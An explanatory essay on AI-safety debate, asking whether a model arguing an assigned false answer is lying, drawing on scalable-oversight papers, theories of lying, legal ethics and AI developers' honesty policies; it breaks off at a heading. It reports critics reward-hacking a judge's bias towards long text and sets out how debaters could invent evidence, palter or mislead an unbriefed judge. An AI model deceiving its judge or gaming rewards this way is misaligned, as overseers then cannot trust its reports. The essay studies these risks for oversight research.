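# Honesty in a reference model that must argue an assigned side in debate

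## How debate assigns sides and what a reference model is for

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot reliably answer. Two models argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the debater the judge picks as the winner. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can give accurate feedback to a stronger system. In many versions of debate, the protocol assigns each debater an answer to defend, so a model regularly has to argue for a false answer that it would reject if asked directly. This can conflict with the common training precaution of keeping the debater's behavior close to that of a second model that developers trust, for instance because it is honest.

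### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a simple game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so each agent does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

Debate depends on the empirical claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, an agent that defends a falsehood should lose to an opponent that exposes it, and self-play (training a model against copies of itself) should push both sides towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues supported this claim with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks a single proposed answer can settle the problems in the class NP, those with quickly checkable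 proofs. Watching perfect players debate would let that judge settle the problems in PSPACE, a class that theorists widely believe to be larger and that includes perfect play in any game of reasonable length. They left it to experiments to determine whether real judges and models come anywhere near this.

Suppose a judge must decide why the captain in a short story turned his ship back. The judge cannot see the story, but the debaters can, and they may quote from it. One debater is assigned answer A, a storm, which is true, and the other is assigned answer B, a mutiny, which is false. The debater with B quotes two sailors grumbling about their rations. The debater with A replies that this happened weeks before the ship turned, and quotes the page where the captain gives the order, which says the barometer is falling. The debater with B now has to explain the barometer away. If debate works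 as intended, the mutiny gets harder to defend with each move, and the judge needs to read only the few lines of the story that are central to the dispute.

The case copies the experimental design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which people debated hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The experimenters randomly assigned each debater one of two answers to defend. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software checked against the text, so a full round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

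In the 2018 debate game, agents don't have to defend an assigned side. Irving and colleagues let both agents give the same answer, and they considered this an advantage because neither player then has the job of fooling the judge. Assigned sides began as a way to test the game. In their experiment with images of handwritten digits, they made one player honest and the other a liar. For a game in which people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, they recommended assigning sides at random, since human players might both be inclined to tell the truth. They reasoned that if the honest player beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and agents that are free to choose will learn it.

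### Four arrangements

Later experiments vary who picks the answer that a model defends and whether anyone argues back. The table assumes that all debaters are copies of one model, as they usually are. In the table's last column, a model "takes an answer to be true" if it consistently gives that answer to neutral questions, however they are worded.

| Arrangement | Who picks the answer | Who argues back | Who must argue against what it takes to be true |
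|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned-side debate | The protocol, usually at random | A second debater with the other answer | One of the two debaters, every time |
| Open debate | One debater | A second debater, who gets the remaining answer | The second debater, nearly every time |
| Consultancy | The protocol, at random | Nobody, though the judge may ask questions | The lone consultant, about half the time |
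| Proposer and critic | The proposer, who writes its own answer | A critic with no assigned answer | Nobody, unless the critic's reward demands it |

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a rater who cannot tell true from false rewards whatever sounds true. Consultancy is also close to everyday use, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. In an open version, the consultant picks its own side.

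Open debate lets one debater choose its side, but the other usually still argues for a false answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, introduced it as the more realistic picture of how developers might train with debate. They ran no new debates for it, but reused their assigned-side transcripts and labelled as the chooser whichever debater held the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. That answer was correct on 88% of questions where the debaters had a source text that the judge lacked, 84% of questions without such a text, and 71% of questions involving images. In those same shares of debates, the opponent was defending a false answer that it would not have chosen.

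*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a proposer-critic format, in which a proposer writes a solution and a critic declares, before any speeches, whether it agrees. They can both win or both lose, so the critic gives up nothing by endorsing a correct solution.

A critic's reward can assign it a side even when its instructions don't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes its critic as having no assigned side, and under one of the two prompts tried, the critic is supposed to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws. But the judge is sampled eight times, the solver's reward is the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining fraction. A critic that confirms a correct solution therefore reduces its own reward. Under the other prompt, the critic is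 supposed to give the strongest evidence against the solution, which at least matches the incentive. Readers of such protocols should check both the instructions and the reward.

### Why designers assign sides

Copies of one model tend to agree. If two copies are asked why the captain turned back, both will usually say it was because of the storm, and the judge will hear two arguments for the same answer. This is a problem only when that answer is wrong. The model tested by Kenton and colleagues in 2024 chose wrongly on 12%, 16% or 29% of questions, and a second copy, choosing freely, would probably have chosen wrongly on them too. Assigning sides ensures that the judge hears a case for the other answer even when the copies agree.

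Assigning true and false sides equally often also keeps the judge from scoring well just by deferring to the model. In his 2024 essay *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger argued that consultants should choose their own side. One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments replied that if a judge knew the model chose correctly 90% of the time, the judge could score 90% by accepting everything it said, and the experiment would measure nothing about the arguments. With an even split, the same strategy scores only 50%. Judges do tend to defer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that their judge, before they retrained it, sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant held the correct answer only half the time.

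Roger argues that assigning sides wastes information. If the best argument for the truth is more convincing than the best argument for the falsehood, a model trained to convince will choose the true side, even if it would rather deceive. One commenter on the essay doubted this premise when there is no opponent, because a lone expert can make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational, and a non-expert judge may well accept it. Elasky and colleagues object that what they call "forced false advocacy" makes consultancy look artificially bad, so debate looks better by comparison than it should. Kenton and colleagues had conceded in 2024 that consultancy with an even split between true and false sides was probably a weak baseline.

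These objections apply more to assigned sides in consultancy than in debate. The experimenter who answered Roger agreed that nobody should use evenly split consultancy to get real answers. In his account, debate training should have the model pick the answer it thinks most likely to win, then debate it against the next most likely. A debater still has to argue for the second answer, so if the model's first choice is the storm, a copy of the model has to argue for the mutiny.

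### Policy, reference model and KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text and the policy is the model itself. Given the story, the question and an instruction to defend B, the model assigns a probability to every speech it might write. Training shifts those probabilities towards speeches that win. For instance, Arnesen and colleagues had their model write pairs of speeches for the same side of the same question, and scored each speech by how confident the judge was expected to be in that side at the end of the debate.

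A reference model is a second model that stays frozen while the policy changes, very often a copy of the policy from before training began. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes the policy for departing from the reference. For each speech the policy writes, the training program calculates the ratio of the probability the policy gave it to the probability the reference would have given it. The penalty grows with the average logarithm of this ratio, and a coefficient sets how much it counts against the reward for winning. The penalty is small if the policy stops doing something the reference does now and then, but large if the policy often does something the reference almost never does.

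Arnesen and colleagues used such a penalty only to keep the policy from sliding into some degenerate way of scoring well. A more ambitious purpose is safety, an idea Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe in their title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. If a trusted policy would almost never take some harmful action, a policy that diverges only slightly from it will also rarely take that action. This is useful in debate because the reward is for persuading the judge, and false claims can be persuasive. If the debater with B makes up a threat from the first mate and the judge believes it, the reward trains the debater to make things up. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics without a word limit came to win on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards longer text. An honest reference gives the invented threat a probability near zero, so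 a policy that regularly invents such threats incurs a large penalty even when the judge doesn't notice.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, a 2026 paper, states a bound on how much the policy's behaviour can differ from the reference model's. On a fixed set of prompts, the rate of any behaviour that a grader can score can differ between the two by at most the square root of half their average divergence.

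If the average divergence is 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the *Evaluation and Restoration* bound limits the shift to ten percentage points. If the reference invents evidence in 1% of its speeches, the policy can do so in at most 11%.

Cohen and colleagues also warn against assuming that a reference model is a trusted policy. Most reference models learned by predicting human text, and predicting honest people is not the same as being honest. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can exploit that probability while diverging little from the reference. The reference therefore has to behave well when told to argue for the mutiny, as well as answer plain questions honestly, because the penalty compares the two models while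 they are arguing the assigned side.

### The conflict

Suppose a developer picks the most honest reference model available and the protocol assigns it B. If honesty means saying only what the model believes to be true, the reference will decline, concede that the storm is the better answer, or argue so weakly that the judge can tell from the tone alone which side is false. The penalty pushes the trained policy toward the same behavior. Under the same bound, if the reference concedes in 95% of the debates where it is assigned the false side, a policy within 0.02 nats of it on those debates must concede in at least 85%. The debater with A then wins without needing to argue well, and the judge learns little on the questions where that debater is wrong.

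Kenton and colleagues saw a version of this problem in 2024. Their debaters had all been trained to be honest, among other qualities, and they suspected that this might hamper whichever debater was assigned the false answer. They suggested repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful. Such models would argue the false answer more forcefully, but the developer would lose the honesty it wanted from the reference model.

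A reference that argues readily for the mutiny has the opposite problem. Someone who marks each sentence of its speeches true or false will find that it tells a judge false things, fluently and on request. They cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the model is playing a role that everyone present understands or would mislead anyone who asked. A developer who selects references by these marks will tend to discard the ones that can argue an assigned side.

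The theory of debate also leaves open what honesty requires of a debater assigned answer B. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what debate training would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. One requirement is that both debaters are honest when both play their best strategies. If the debaters choose their answers, that can mean that each defends what it takes to be true, but if the protocol assigns B to one of them, honesty has to mean something else or the requirement fails by design. It is also unclear whether practice in arguing for B changes what the model says when someone asks it plainly why the captain turned back.

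## Whether arguing for an assigned falsehood is lying

The debater assigned B tells the judge that a mutiny turned the ship, although it would say the storm did if asked plainly. Whether this is a lie depends on the definition of lying, and the definitions philosophers have proposed disagree about cases like this one. Philosophers wrote these definitions for people. For a model, "belief" again means its consistent answer to neutral questions, and "intention" means the result its instructions and training are meant to produce. In a debate, that result is the judge picking its side.

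The debater's speech contains an assigned thesis, "A mutiny turned the ship," and reports of evidence, such as "Two sailors grumble about their rations," which the debater selected from a story that the judge cannot see. The definitions differ mainly in how they treat the thesis.

### What the main definitions imply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of lying, which is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. The debater with B fits this definition because it addresses the judge and is trying to get the judge to accept the mutiny. An actor with a false line doesn't fit, because he doesn't intend the audience to believe it. The debater has lied even if its opponent refutes it at once, because a statement can be a lie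 without anyone believing it.

The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to address someone it takes to be a person, which rules out lying to a robot or a model judge. But the same encyclopedia entry allows that a customer who types false answers into a cash machine lies to the bank. A developer who trains on a model judge's verdicts is in the same position as the bank, so a debater that argues a falsehood to the judge could be lying to the developer.

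In Bernard Williams's version, the liar instead intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes the statement. The debater assigned B has no such intention if the judge knows that the protocol picked its side, so on this version it isn't lying. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan reached a similar result by arguing that a speaker asserts a claim only when the speaker thinks the conditions justify the hearer in believing that the speaker accepts it. In their example, borrowed from Kant, a robber grabs a victim by the throat and demands to know where the money is. The robber has no right to expect sincerity, so a victim who says "I have no money" hasn't asserted anything and therefore hasn't lied. A judge who knows that a coin toss gave the debater B also has no reason to think that the debater accepts B.

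Thomas Carson's definition of lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. He holds that a person lies when they make a false statement they don't believe while warranting its truth, meaning that they guarantee, openly or by implication, that it is true. He applies this to two hardened negotiators who each know that the other routinely misstates his limits. When one says "That is the highest I can go", he doesn't guarantee that this is true, so he isn't lying. The debater assigned B is in much the same position. Everyone present knows that one of the two debaters is defending a false answer, so neither debater guarantees their thesis.

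Carson criticised Chisholm and Feehan's definition of lying because it implies that a notorious liar cannot lie to people who he knows distrust him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Carson's own definition seems to have the same result. It would be absurd if a debater became honest merely because judges had stopped believing it. Distinguishing a bad reputation from a rule avoids this problem. The judge of a debate discounts the thesis because the protocol assigned it before anyone spoke, and would discount it equally from the most truthful model available. A hearer can infer from a reputation for lying only that the speaker breaks its guarantees.

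Andreas Stokke's account makes it harder to say that the debater isn't lying. In *Lying and Asserting* (2013), he holds that to lie is to assert what one believes to be false, and that to assert something is to say it and thereby propose adding it to the common ground. The common ground is whatever everyone in a conversation accepts for the conversation's purposes, and believes that everyone accepts. In a later version, described by the philosopher Marsili, the speaker proposes adding the claim to the "official" common ground. *Lying and Insincerity*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, recounts Stokke's example of a witness in Coppola's *Godfather* films who tells a court that he never knew the godfather, although he has signed a statement to the contrary. The witness deceives nobody, but he proposes that the court officially accept a falsehood.

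On the plainest reading, the debater with B does the same, since it proposes that the judge accept the mutiny and the judge's verdict is the official outcome. A defender of the debater could reply that the two sides share no record while they are still contesting every claim, so a speech only submits the mutiny for decision. Whether the debater is lying then depends on what counts as official, which critics of Stokke have found hard to define. In one objection, two party guests talk about "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass contains something else. They accept the martini for convenience, and joining in a pretence doesn't seem like asserting anything. This objection does little to help the debater, because it wants more than a pretence from the judge.

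Roy Sorensen also thinks that people can lie without trying to deceive. He calls a lie bald-faced when everyone present knows the statement is false. In one example, a telephone caller hears a maestro playing the piano, and his servant tells her that she is only hearing him dust the keys. Sorensen counts the servant's statement as an assertion because it has "narrow plausibility", meaning that someone who had access only to the statement might believe it. The mutiny thesis easily passes that test. Sorensen never fully defines assertion, so his account doesn't strictly settle the debater's case. But he calls the negotiator's false limit a bald-faced lie, where Carson sees no lie, and he would probably say the same of the debater's claim.

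A debate speech is not itself a bald-faced lie, however, because the judge doesn't know which of the two answers is false and the debater hopes to get the false one accepted. For philosophers who reject Sorensen's and Stokke's approach, this makes the speech a clearer case of assertion than a bald-faced lie is. Daniel Harris, in *Intentionalism and Bald-Faced Lies* (2020), defends the older view that asserting something means openly intending the addressee to believe it, and explains some bald-faced lies as irrational attempts to deceive. The debater's attempt to get the judge to believe the mutiny, by contrast, is rational.

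| Account | Besides disbelieving the thesis, the liar ... | Judge knows the side was assigned | Judge takes the thesis for the debater's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | intends the judge to believe it | Lie | Lie |
| Williams | intends the judge to think the debater believes it | No lie | Lie, if the debater means to exploit the mistake |
| Chisholm and Feehan | thinks the judge is entitled to take it as sincere | No lie | Lie, if the debater is aware of the mistake |
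| Carson | guarantees its truth | No lie | Lie, unless the debater thinks it is giving no guarantee |
| Stokke | proposes it for the official common ground | Lie, on the plainest reading | Lie |
| Sorensen | asserts it | Probably a lie | Lie |

The accounts differ on whether a setting can cancel the usual assurance that speakers mean what they say. Williams, Chisholm and Feehan, and Carson all hold that lying depends on that assurance. Under the traditional definition, whether a statement is a lie depends only on what the speaker is trying to get the hearer to believe.

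Research on what people call a lie gives some support to both sides. Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, report two earlier experiments. Coleman and Kay (1981) asked people to rate statements from 1, surely not a lie, to 7, surely a lie. Standard lies averaged 6.96. Statements that the speaker believed false but made without intending to deceive averaged 4.70, still above the midpoint. Taylor, Lussier and Maring (2003) found that both children and adults called it lying when a character said something false that everyone in the story knew to be false. When the researchers added the usual signs of pretending, such as taking on a role for fun, both groups consistently distinguished pretending from lying. A clearly marked role therefore changes what people call a lie, though nobody in these stories was playing a role to win an argument.

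The accounts based on assurance are more useful to a developer choosing a reference model. The developer needs to know whether the model's assurances can be trusted, and arguing for the mutiny only under announced rules does not violate them. Someone who prefers the traditional definition can still run assigned-side debates, but has to call them permitted lying and would need another term to distinguish a good debater from one that makes up evidence.

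### Where AI developers draw the line

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its Claude models to behave, sets a standard of honesty stricter than most people's and rules out even white lies. But the standard covers only sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. It doesn't cover performative assertions, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views. The model therefore isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, though it might add a caveat, or when it says something false because the user asked it to play a role or to lie to them.

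The phrase "both speakers know" makes this test close to Carson's. The person who asks for an essay is usually the one who reads it, but in a debate the developer asks for the argument and the judge reads it, so it is the judge who has to know that the debater is not speaking for itself.

Anthropic also forbids deception, which it defines as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly agreed to hear untruths, though critics have long complained that definitions of lying like his are too lax. Someone who agrees to judge a debate consents to hearing a case for a false answer, but hardly to hearing about pages that don't exist.

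Selective emphasis is a less clear case. The constitution lists it as a method of deception, yet an advocate for either side has to be selective. If consent is the test, selection is acceptable to the extent that the judge understands each debater will leave out what hurts its case. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it, so it might not apply at all to a model trained only to debate.

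OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) permits one-sided writing more directly. The model takes an objective point of view by default, but it should generally fulfil requests to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. When a user in one example asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the approved reply simply makes the case. When a user writes that taxes are bad and adds "Change my mind", the approved reply argues for taxes, with a note that most persuasion is "permitted by request". When a user asks for an essay praising Stalin, the approved reply mentions the millions of deaths his regime caused before arguing in his favour.

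The two companies differ more over a reader who doesn't know about the instructions. OpenAI treats "do not lie" as a default that an explicit instruction from a developer or user can override. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the approved reply begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know about the developer's instruction, and relies on its usage policies to deal with developers who use the model to deceive people. Under this rule, the debater with B may argue for the mutiny because the developer told it to, whether or not the judge knows. Under Anthropic's definition of a performative assertion, the judge must also know that the debater isn't stating its own view.

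A developer looking for a reference model should therefore find out which of these two permissions a candidate has learned. Models trained on either would behave alike in front of a well-informed judge but could behave very differently when the judge has been told nothing.

### How lawyers and student debaters justify it

Courts have relied on assigned advocacy for centuries and have detailed rules for it. Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 3.1 allows a lawyer to advance a claim or defence only if it has a non-frivolous basis in law and fact. The lawyer needn't believe that the claim is right or that it will succeed. As an exception, a criminal defence lawyer may make the prosecution prove every element of its case even when the lawyer has no argument against it.

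Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to the court, fail to correct one they have made, or offer evidence they know to be false. They must also tell the court about binding legal authority against their client if the other side hasn't. They have no general duty to volunteer damaging facts, because finding those is the opponent's job. But in a hearing where only one side appears, Rule 3.3(d) requires the lawyer to disclose all the material facts they know, including harmful ones, because no opponent is there to present them.

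Rule 3.4(e) forbids a lawyer at trial to assert personal knowledge of the disputed facts, except as a witness, or to state a personal opinion on whether a cause is just, a witness credible or an accused person guilty. A lawyer may argue that "the evidence shows that he was at home" but may not say "I believe my client," even when it is true. The rule is meant to leave the jury with only the evidence and the reasoning to go on. If lawyers could vouch for the clients they believed in, juries would take a lawyer's silence as a sign of doubt, and lawyers with bad cases would be under pressure to vouch falsely.

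American debate teachers disagreed about a similar question in the 1950s. College tournaments commonly required each team to argue for the motion in some rounds and against it in others. This became controversial when the national topic for 1954–55 was whether the United States should recognise communist China, and the military and naval academies did not let their teams take part. In *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* (1957), Richard Murphy argued that debate is a form of public speaking and that a public statement commits the speaker. He thought students should study every side of a question but argue publicly only for the side they had come to believe.

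Nicholas Cripe replied the same year with *Debating Both Sides in Tournaments Is Ethical*, and George Dell followed in 1958 with *In Defense of Debating Both Sides*. Their central defence was that a tournament is an educational exercise. The judge scores the students' skill, knows that they will switch sides in the next round, and doesn't take a speech as a statement of what the speaker believes. This answers Murphy's point about commitment well enough, but it only partly justifies AI debate. An AI debater is in one respect more like a lawyer than a student, because the judge has to decide which answer is true and the developer then uses that decision.

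Murphy's deeper worry was about habit. James Boswell, then a young Scottish advocate, had raised the same worry with Samuel Johnson nearly two centuries earlier, in a conversation his *Life of Johnson* records under 1768. Boswell asked about supporting a cause that one knows to be bad. Johnson replied that a lawyer doesn't know a cause is bad until the judge decides. He said the lawyer must state the facts fairly and not lie to the judge, but an argument that doesn't convince the lawyer may still convince the judge, and then the judge may be right and the lawyer wrong.

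Boswell then asked whether feigning warmth and opinions damages a lawyer's honesty, and whether he might come to do the same among friends. Johnson said no. Everybody knows that a lawyer is paid to feign warmth for his client, he said, so it isn't really deception, and the lawyer stops when he leaves court. Johnson compared him to a man paid to tumble on his hands, who will not continue to do so "when he should walk on his feet".

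Johnson's two answers need different kinds of support. His first answer, that advocacy is not deceit because the audience knows the advocate's role, can be assessed by argument. His second, that advocates leave the habit in the courtroom, is a prediction about behaviour, and he supported it only by comparing the advocate to a tumbler. Experiments can test this prediction directly in language models.

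His reply about bad causes also fits some debates better than others. When a question is hard and the model answers it differently from one attempt to the next, the model may not know which side is bad until someone has argued both. The debater assigned B can't claim that uncertainty when it has the page with the falling barometer in front of it.

### The judge is supposed to believe the debater

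Arguing for B differs from acting because the debater is trying to make the judge believe B, and its training rewards it for succeeding. An actor who plays a mutineer doesn't want the audience to believe that a mutiny really happened. Knowing that the side was assigned keeps the judge from assuming that the debater believes B, but the judge can still make the mistake that matters, which is to believe something false about the ship.

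The best reply is that the debater with B need not ask the judge to take its word. Charles Fried wrote that someone who asserts a thing invites belief based less on the evidence than on faith in the speaker. In Paul Faulkner's similar account of telling, the speaker wants to be believed because the hearer recognises that the speaker wants it. The debater gives the judge quotations and an argument, which the judge can weigh without trusting the debater, while an opponent with access to the same story tries to show what is wrong with them. If the judge still concludes that there was a mutiny, the debater has contributed to an error but has not betrayed anyone's trust.

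This reply seems right to the extent that the debate works this way. Several conditions have to hold, and ordinary protocols can violate each of them.

The judge must know that the protocol assigned the debater's side, and the debater must have good reason to think the judge knows. If the judge takes the speech as the model's own opinion, the debater is again asking for trust. A debater that wrongly thinks the judge knows may not be lying. Arico and Fallis describe Carson's example of a busy politician who makes up a story about his opponent because he thinks he is on a comedy programme, when he is on the evening news. Carson held that the politician guarantees that the story is true without realising it and so doesn't lie, but the viewers are still deceived. In a badly run debate, the fault would likewise be with whoever failed to brief the judge.

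Announcing the assignment in the protocol is safer than having the debater add a disclaimer. On Carson's account, a disclaimer such as "I hope that you will not believe me" cancels the speaker's guarantee of truth. Don Fallis thinks that a speaker who adds one can still be lying, because the norm against saying what one believes to be false still applies. An announced rule of debate suspends that norm for both sides with respect to the thesis.

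The assignment also has to be independent of what the debater believes. In an open debate, the first debater picks its answer, so the judge can reasonably infer something about its belief from that choice. If it picks an answer it thinks is false because that answer looks easier to argue for, it can no longer claim that its choice gave the judge no information about its belief. Only its opponent can still claim this, because it has to take whatever answer is left.

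A debater must believe any claim that the judge has to take on trust. The announcement covers the thesis and the argument for it, but not a threat from the first mate that appears nowhere in the story. The judge can't look up the threat and will take it as an accurate report unless the rules warn otherwise, and such a warning would make both sides' quotations worthless. Even where software checks the quotations, as in the experiments by Michael and colleagues, a debater could misdescribe a page it didn't quote. An invented threat is a lie on both the traditional definition and Carson's. So is a false claim about the debater itself, such as "I have read the whole story and I am certain". Rule 3.4(e) bars lawyers from appealing to this kind of trust in court.

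True statements can also mislead. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and most don't count it as a lie, because Mary believes what she says. The debater assigned B palters if it quotes the grumbling sailors and lets the judge assume they grumbled on the day the ship turned, when it knows they grumbled weeks earlier.

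An opponent who has read the same pages can supply the omitted date. Lawyers may leave damaging facts to the other side for the same reason. This works only if the opponent notices the omission and has room to correct it. When each turn allows a few hundred characters, a debater can imply more false things than its opponent can answer. A consultancy has no opponent, so the lawyers' rule for one-sided hearings is the better model. Under that rule, a consultant assigned the false side would itself have to disclose the falling barometer. Doing so would usually defeat its case, so it can seldom both argue effectively and avoid deceiving the judge.

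Finally, the role has to end when someone sincerely asks what the model believes. Anthropic argues that a model can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, partly because the user can still ask what the model really thinks of it. If a judge or developer steps outside the debate and asks plainly why the captain turned back, they are asking for a sincere assertion. A model that still answers "a mutiny" while believing it was the storm is lying on every one of these definitions.

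## What an honest debater may do on the false side

A debater that may argue for B still needs to know which arguments it may use. Theorists have proved that honest debaters can win under certain rules, but their proofs describe honest play mainly for a debater whose claim is true, so they offer limited guidance on arguing for B.

### The gap in the theory

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) study yes-or-no questions that a long, fully specified procedure could answer, where some steps require human judgement. Debater A argues for yes and debater B for no. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than the procedure requires, and the judge does far less.

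In one debate protocol, debater A writes out every step of the procedure, and debater B names a step that B claims A got wrong. The judge checks only that step, and A wins if it is correct.

An honest debater on the true side provably wins against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. When the true answer is yes, A wins by running the procedure and copying out the result. When it is no, B wins by running the procedure, comparing its own record with A's, and naming a step where A went wrong. Such a step must exist, because a correct run would have ended in no.

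Suppose A has written out a correct case for the storm. B reruns the procedure and finds no discrepancy, so it knows that A is right. The rules allow B only to say where a mistake is, so it must make a false accusation whichever step it names. A debater A with a false claim has a similar problem, since running the procedure honestly would give the answer "no" and refute its own side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "one debater will be honest and the other will be dishonest". That is enough for their theorem, but it gives no guidance for a model assigned the false side half the time by a coin toss.

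Their protocol for uncertain human judgements gives B more freedom. A states a probability for each step, and B may stop the debate at any step and have the judge sample human opinions on it. An honest B stops the debate only if A has broken the rules, so a B that finds nothing wrong can stay silent and let A's answer stand, which amounts to conceding. The payoffs may discourage this, because the proof guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, so a debater willing to accuse falsely might win up to 40% of the time.

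In these protocols A has to write out the whole argument, so an honest B can always find a mistake if there is one. But the whole argument is often too long to write out. If A instead splits its claim into parts and B picks one to pursue, A can hide a mistake where nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which A falsely claims that a large number is prime. A divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows B that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take too long for any computer, so B knows there is an error but not where it is. A critic that finds no error in such a debate therefore can't conclude that there is none.

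The proposed remedy is for B to state probabilities instead of making accusations. A might split the storm answer into "the barometer was falling", "the captain saw it" and "he turned back for that reason", and B might give these 99%, 95% and 80%. A then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, and is rewarded more for correctly identifying a larger error. If one of ten parts is false and neither debater can tell which, B can give each part a 10% chance of being false, and A gains little by challenging any of them. B never has to say anything it thinks is false. The drawback is that the protocol also rejects some correct arguments, those that a small change in the probabilities of their parts would overturn.

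Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, ask even less of B. In their example, A argues that most research papers in a field support some assumption by claiming that two-thirds of them do. If most don't, A must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so B has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported one by picking at random among those A counts as supporting the assumption. If A claims only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the result, and B can win by showing that the argument is fragile. B doesn't have to decide whether any particular paper is misreported. When A has a correct answer and a sturdy argument for it, A wins whatever B does, so B loses nothing by following the procedure honestly.

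This gives a critic something honest to do when it can find no error. But the debate has to be repeated, because the chance of catching a false claim shrinks with every level of argument. With a one in four chance at each of three levels, it could be as low as one in 64 per debate. Both protocols also let A choose its own answer, so neither provides an honest strategy for a debater that has to affirm the mutiny.

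### Five standards

Designers who assign sides therefore have to set the standard of honesty themselves. The table lists five standards, from loosest to strictest, each with a speech it would allow the debater assigned B to give. In every case, the judge knows that the protocol picked the side.

| Standard | What the debater with B might say |
|---|---|
| Argue by any means | "The first mate told the captain to turn back or lose his ship. The page with the order doesn't mention the weather." |
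| Invent no evidence | "Two sailors grumbled about their rations. No captain turns back for a falling barometer alone, so he must have feared his crew." |
| Assert no premise believed false | "Two sailors grumbled about their rations, and hungry crews have mutinied before. A captain who feared his crew would want a respectable excuse, and bad weather is one." |
| Raise only the most doubtful point, without calling it an error | "The barometer was falling when the captain gave the order. Check whether the page says that this was his reason." |
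| Say openly when the other side is right | "The rules gave me the mutiny, but the storm is the right answer. The barometer was falling, and the crew's only complaints came weeks earlier." |

If a debater may argue by any means, there are no rules to check its speech against, and the judge learns almost nothing from the speech alone, since any sentence in it could be made up. The opponent can refute the claim about the weather by quoting the barometer. The first mate's threat is harder to answer, because no quotation can show that something appears nowhere in the story. The opponent might need the whole text to disprove a threat that the debater invented in one sentence.

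A ban on invented evidence removes that burden. The judge can trust that the sailors' complaint is in the story, and anyone with the text can confirm it. The opponent still has to supply the date of the complaint and answer the claim that no captain turns back for a barometer alone. The debater may well believe this claim is false, but searching the story cannot disprove it because it is about captains in general.

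The third standard forbids that claim too. The judge then hears the best case for the mutiny that the model can build from things it believes, and can learn something if that case is weak. The opponent only has to answer the inference, by pointing out that the grumbling came weeks earlier and that nobody threatened the captain. The debater can still mislead by leaving out the date. Checking compliance takes a lot of work because it depends on what the model believes. A developer would have to list the premises, ask the model about each one several times in neutral wording outside the debate, and count how many it rejects. The model will answer inconsistently about some premises, and the test can't settle whether it believes those.

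Under the fourth standard, the judge learns where to look but hears no case for the mutiny. The opponent has to strengthen one step, perhaps by quoting the captain's reason or by admitting that the story leaves it implicit. The transcript shows whether the debater called the point an error, but it is harder to tell whether the point was the most doubtful one. A debater could send the judge to a harmless step, or word its pointer to sound like an accusation.

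When the debater concedes, the judge learns the model's own opinion and the opponent has nothing left to answer. Requiring a concession is the strictest standard but among the easiest to check, because the developer only has to compare the speech with the model's sincere answer to one question. Like the check on premises, this check assumes that the model answers sincerely outside the debate.

### Two prompts for a critic

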